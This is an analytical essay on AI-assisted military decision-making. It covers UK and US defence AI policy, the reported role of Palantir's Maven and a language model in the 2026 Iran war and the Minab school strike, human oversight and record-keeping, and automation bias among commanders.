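| Give each group explanations suited to its needs | Should |
| Identify other sources of information besides the machine's advice | Should |

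The ministry does not require a reason for each recommendation. It concedes that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be difficult or impossible, and relies on testing to show how a system performs overall. This is a defensible way to approve a system, but it doesn't help a commander judge a single recommendation. The last row of the table is more useful for that. In it, the ministry wants other sources identified so that people can see how much influence the machine has. If the column's only other source is the last village and nobody has called it, the machine's influence is almost total.

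Teams that can't comply with the directive's compulsory requirements may adapt them if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. However, staff must always take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Each major defence organisation also needs a senior officer for responsible AI, and the UK Defence Journal reports that all of them have appointed one.

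### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

In a January memorandum, the Department of War (2026) made speed its priority. It ordered its AI office to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. According to the memorandum, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum mentions "interpretable results" only for a project on deterrence, and does not require planning software to explain its outputs.

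The memorandum's order to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, testing and certification, among other things, is ambiguous. It could mean removing whatever delays testing, or removing testing that delays deployment. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. In Defense One's (2026) interpretation, the strategy also counts responsible AI and ethics as blockers. The memorandum covers those in a separate paragraph, but that paragraph orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy, which could still weaken the guidance.

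The 30-day target leaves little time for the testing a new model needs. Supporting a claim of 95% reliability in five kinds of situation took 295 trials without a failure. A headquarters that wanted those results before using the new model would have to run about ten trials a day, and start again when the next model arrived.

The department will also decide which AI projects keep their funding by measuring usage and mission impact. Usage is a poor way to judge a tool that gives advice, because it falls when officers rightly ignore the tool, as they might in a district where armed groups have started to disguise their vehicles.

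### Questions to settle before and during use

CSET's 2025 framework is a more practical guide for commanders than most of these rules. It has three parts: the system's scope, its underlying data, and how people and the machine work together. Each part can be turned into questions for the column's headquarters.

| | Before the operation | During the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | For which tasks, places and conditions do we have test results? Which uses do we forbid? | How does today differ from those conditions? Is the machine predicting a driving time or somebody's intentions? |
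| Data | Where did the 5% figure for armed groups with luggage come from? Who could have distorted it? | How old is the newest report on the vehicles? Which reports are missing? |
| People and machine | Has each operator passed a test on the machine's known failures? | Did the commander form a view before seeing the recommendation? Who can stop the plan, and will they have time? |

The question about forbidden uses matters most for language models, which will answer almost anything. CSET warns that flexible systems without clear limits confuse their operators and invite misuse, so it wants commanders to set when, where and in what context staff may use them. For example, the column's headquarters might allow the machine to recommend routes in two districts where engineers have inspected the bridges, but not to judge who is in parked vehicles. The headquarters could relax or tighten these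 limits as conditions change.

CSET also warns that when a tool seems easy to use, a headquarters can conclude that it needs fewer people or less time for a decision, especially in an emergency, when it is more willing to take risks. Questioning the machine won't reveal this, so the commander has to ask whether the staff who used to phone the villages still have that job.

To keep the answers current, CSET also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations and that units renew their certification regularly. An officer in each unit would collect reports of the machine's flaws and the users' mistakes, as safety officers already do for accidents.

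### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used decision support on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main platform was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven also picked the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action. These included the direction of attack and the munitions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Israel's forces used Maven too.

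CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't show that people checked carelessly. If each target needed ten minutes of checking, seven reviewers on duty at all times could have kept up. But with this many targets, even a low error rate matters. If 1% of the records behind 1,000 targets were badly out of date, ten targets would be wrong, regardless of how fast the planning went.

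Accounts disagree about what Maven's language model, Anthropic's Claude, did in the campaign.

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarises documents.
- Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) has it ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes.
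- According to The New York Times (2026), it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.
- The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Summarising a file and proposing a target carry very different risks, so this disagreement is important. The military's own logs could probably settle it.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, while Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. The school also had its own website.

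Later reports agree that old intelligence was a cause. Sources briefed on early findings told CNN that US Central Command had set the coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the analyst's observations went into a system not connected to the main targeting database.

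Reports of AI's role changed between March and July. In March, Albergotti's unnamed sources blamed people, because the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades. They said reviewers who noticed something odd could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone did. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that officers had ignored alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency".

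In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry had found that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence (summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The officials also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff and to the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools that recheck intelligence for inconsistencies.

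Bloomberg's account and CNN's can both be true. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from the one staff expected to warn them. If it was the same program, staff ignored the warnings they were counting on.

Several points are still unknown. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target, but The New Indian Express stresses that the reporting doesn't show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said in general terms that people make the final decisions. Retired General David Petraeus said only that he believes a person did so in the Minab strike. Nobody outside the inquiry knows what the screen showed that person, or for how long.

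The Pentagon's report might answer some of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, a finding that concerns the state's conduct regardless of what its software did.

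If the reports are right, a faithful explanation of the target would not have saved the school. The explanation would have been "Revolutionary Guard facility, according to the intelligence database", which was the real reason but was out of date. The reviewers needed to know when somebody had last looked at the site. Likewise, when a map marks a bridge "passable", the display should show the date of the last inspection beside the label, and the machine should not recommend crossing if nobody has inspected the bridge since the last flood.

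### What an approval button proves

In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* considered who controls a decision prepared by a machine. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as Military Times reported. She argued that the person who presses the button often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. In Ukraine, she said, AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes.

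The commission opened with an example of the judgement that witnesses feared losing. In Kirkuk in 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An officer deciding from a distant screen whether to approve fire would not have had the evidence Ellison used, though one good decision doesn't show how often soldiers read faces correctly.

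Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted Congress to consider more than how autonomous a system is. He asked whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment added that people set the rules before the machine runs. If a commander has decided that some level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that decision, and even a perfect audit of the software would not examine it.

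Mysyshyn's point also suggests a way to measure control. An officer whose log shows approval of all 100 recommendations may have carefully reviewed good advice or not reviewed it at all. An evaluator can distinguish these in exercises by planting ten wrong recommendations among the hundred. An officer who stops six of them has some control, while one who stops none has no real control. The time between display and approval is weaker evidence, because an officer who has watched the vehicles for an hour may need only ten seconds to decide.

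The public currently cannot learn how often AI contributes to a mistake. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA noted that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties does not have to mention AI. The department's inspector general found in May that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and that a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting.

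### When speed protects people

The witnesses' worry about speed has a serious answer. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May about a tool his staff had used since the first day of the war. He said staff previously needed 20 to 30 minutes to pass top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a cockpit or a drone's control station. This took two to three seconds when AI programs converted the data to a lower classification.

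An aircraft flying at 300 km/h covers 100 to 150 km in 20 to 30 minutes, so the old warning could arrive after the aircraft had passed the missile battery. Conley said his command had data showing that the tool "saved a lot of aircraft". He did not give a number, and one would be hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened to the aircraft that changed course if they had not.

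His example supports speed for warnings more than for attacks. A crew that receives a false warning may make a needless detour, which it can correct later. A missile launched because of a false report can't be recalled, and striking a fixed site a minute sooner protects nobody if the site will still be there tomorrow. Similarly, the column should let the machine signal "stop" without the commander's approval, but not order the first truck onto the bridge.

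### Blame for following and for refusing

Commanders can expect criticism whether they follow or overrule a warning or recommendation. At Minab, officials faulted staff for relying on software. One day after Minab, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, and a surviving officer has accused senior leaders of ignoring warnings about its thin defences. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army's investigators concluded leaders had made every effort to prevent the deaths. Nobody has reported that those warnings came from AI, but a commander who had overruled a machine's warning before such an attack would face the same accusation, and a saved screen would serve as evidence.

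Inquiries that start from bad outcomes can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that over 100 decisions at the bridge, a commander misses four of the machine's ten errors and wrongly overrules nine of its right answers. In nine of these 13 mistakes, the commander overruled the machine. An investigator who saw only those 13 files would advise commanders to overrule the machine less often, even though catching its other six errors saved far more time than the nine needless drone flights took.

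Officers will adapt to whichever mistake their superiors punish. If refusing the machine ends careers, they will approve everything it recommends, and their approval will no longer be a check on it. If they are punished for following it, they will send the drone every time and waste an hour in the 90 cases out of 100 where the group is a family. An inquiry should therefore judge a decision by what the commander knew and had time to find out, and compare it with decisions that turned out well.

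Responsibility also extends beyond the commander. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that people remain responsible for what AI does, including people other than the operator. It requires the chain of governance to name who is responsible for each contribution, such as ensuring that training data is correct. Palantir's statement about Minab shows why this must be agreed in advance. If the supplier does not answer for stale data and the staff expect its software to catch it, nobody checks whether the data is current. For the column, the supplier could answer for the planner's arithmetic, the intelligence officer for the 5% figure, and the brigade for sending a machine into a district where nobody had tested it. The commander would still answer for how much danger the column accepted.

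### A record that others could check

An inquiry can judge a decision fairly only if somebody recorded it before anyone knew the outcome. For the bridge, if the commander sent the drone and dusk was at 18:30, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Bridge case |
|---|---|
| The order and how the commander read it | "Secure the bridge and reach the town before dark"; read "secure" as safe passage; asked the superior at 14:05, no reply |
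| The system | Versions and settings of the planner and language model, with the full instructions they received |
| The evidence, with its source and time | Heat sensor 13:40, roof camera 13:50, bridge inspection nine days old, nothing from the last village |
| Assumptions and who supplied them | 5% of armed groups carry luggage (intelligence officer, from a neighbouring district); 12 hours for meeting an armed group (brigade staff) |
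| The commander's first view | Send the drone, entered at 14:08, before seeing the recommendation |
| What the screen showed | Cross, 3.0 hours; drone, 3.4; north road, 6.0; evacuees 90%; crossing is faster above 83% |
| The decision and the reason | Drone sent at 14:12, because nobody could confirm the 5% figure here |
| The result | Evacuees; crossed at 15:12, reached the town at 17:12 |

An investigator could see from this record that the commander overruled a recommendation that turned out to be right, that doing so delayed the column by an hour, and that the column still arrived in daylight. The investigator could also see that nobody called the village, a weakness that would be easy to overlook without the entry for missing evidence.

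The record should include what was on the commander's screen, because a log of the system's data doesn't show what the commander saw. At Minab, the analyst's observations were in another system. The record should also include the language model's written reasoning and its final answer. An investigator needs to rerun the planner only once on the saved inputs, but would have to run the same version of the language model many times to learn whether its original answer was typical. The Minab inquiry began in March and was still unpublished in October, while the Pentagon wants its forces to have each new model within 30 days. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to keep old versions available for inquiries.

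Keeping the record must not take too much of the commander's time. Software can save everything except how the commander interpreted the order, the commander's initial view, and the reason for the decision. The commander can state all three over a radio in under a minute. A busier commander might record only the reason.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The boards would also need records of uneventful decisions. With only 13 files about mistakes, a board couldn't tell whether the machine was wrong in 13 cases out of 20 or out of 2,000. At the hearing, Feldstein similarly called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets accurately.

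Records can also make decisions worse. Officers who expect a hostile reader may write to satisfy that reader, or follow the machine because rejecting its recommendation takes longer to justify. To reduce this, the form should require a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, and superiors should also read some records of decisions that turned out well.

### Whether long use wears away judgement

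A commander may keep perfect records and still become a worse judge of the machine over the years. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that AI changes the conditions in which officers form their judgement. The Prussian theorist Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat hold that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated practice in deciding for themselves.

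They describe three ways machines could erode it. Officers may make a habit of deferring to the machine. Headquarters that share software may come to think alike, so none of them notices what the software misses. And designers may build political or ethical choices into the system where commanders can't see them. At the bridge, whoever entered 12 hours for meeting an armed group made such a choice.

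The argument is plausible, but the evidence they cite for deference doesn't show a loss of skill. They report research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. An officer could do that on the first day with a new machine, before any skill had faded. Pfaff's warning that people lose skills they no longer use also lacks evidence of such a loss in commanders. To show that skills fade, researchers would have to test officers without the machine before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar officers who had not used it.

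The damage may also be smaller in some areas. An officer can't lose a skill that the job never taught, such as telling armed men from evacuees. Officers could learn more from a machine that recorded each prediction and later displayed the outcome than they do from ordinary service. Losing the ability to calculate travel times by hand matters little while the machine works, but even then the commander must be able to notice when a travel time makes no sense in order to review the machine's output.

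A headquarters can test for this decline without waiting for researchers. If its officers make the right choice in 80% of test cases without the machine, detecting a fall to 70% with reasonable confidence takes about 290 decisions before and 290 after, or 15 officers deciding about 20 cases each time. The second set of cases has to be new but as hard as the first. If the scores fall, officers should decide more of their real cases before they see a recommendation, which gives them practice and takes little extra time.

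Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also recommend exercises in which officers deliberately challenge the machine's advice, and a fallback that works without computers. Some of the unaided sessions should therefore use only a paper map and a radio, because an enemy who wants the bridge may jam the machine before the column arrives.
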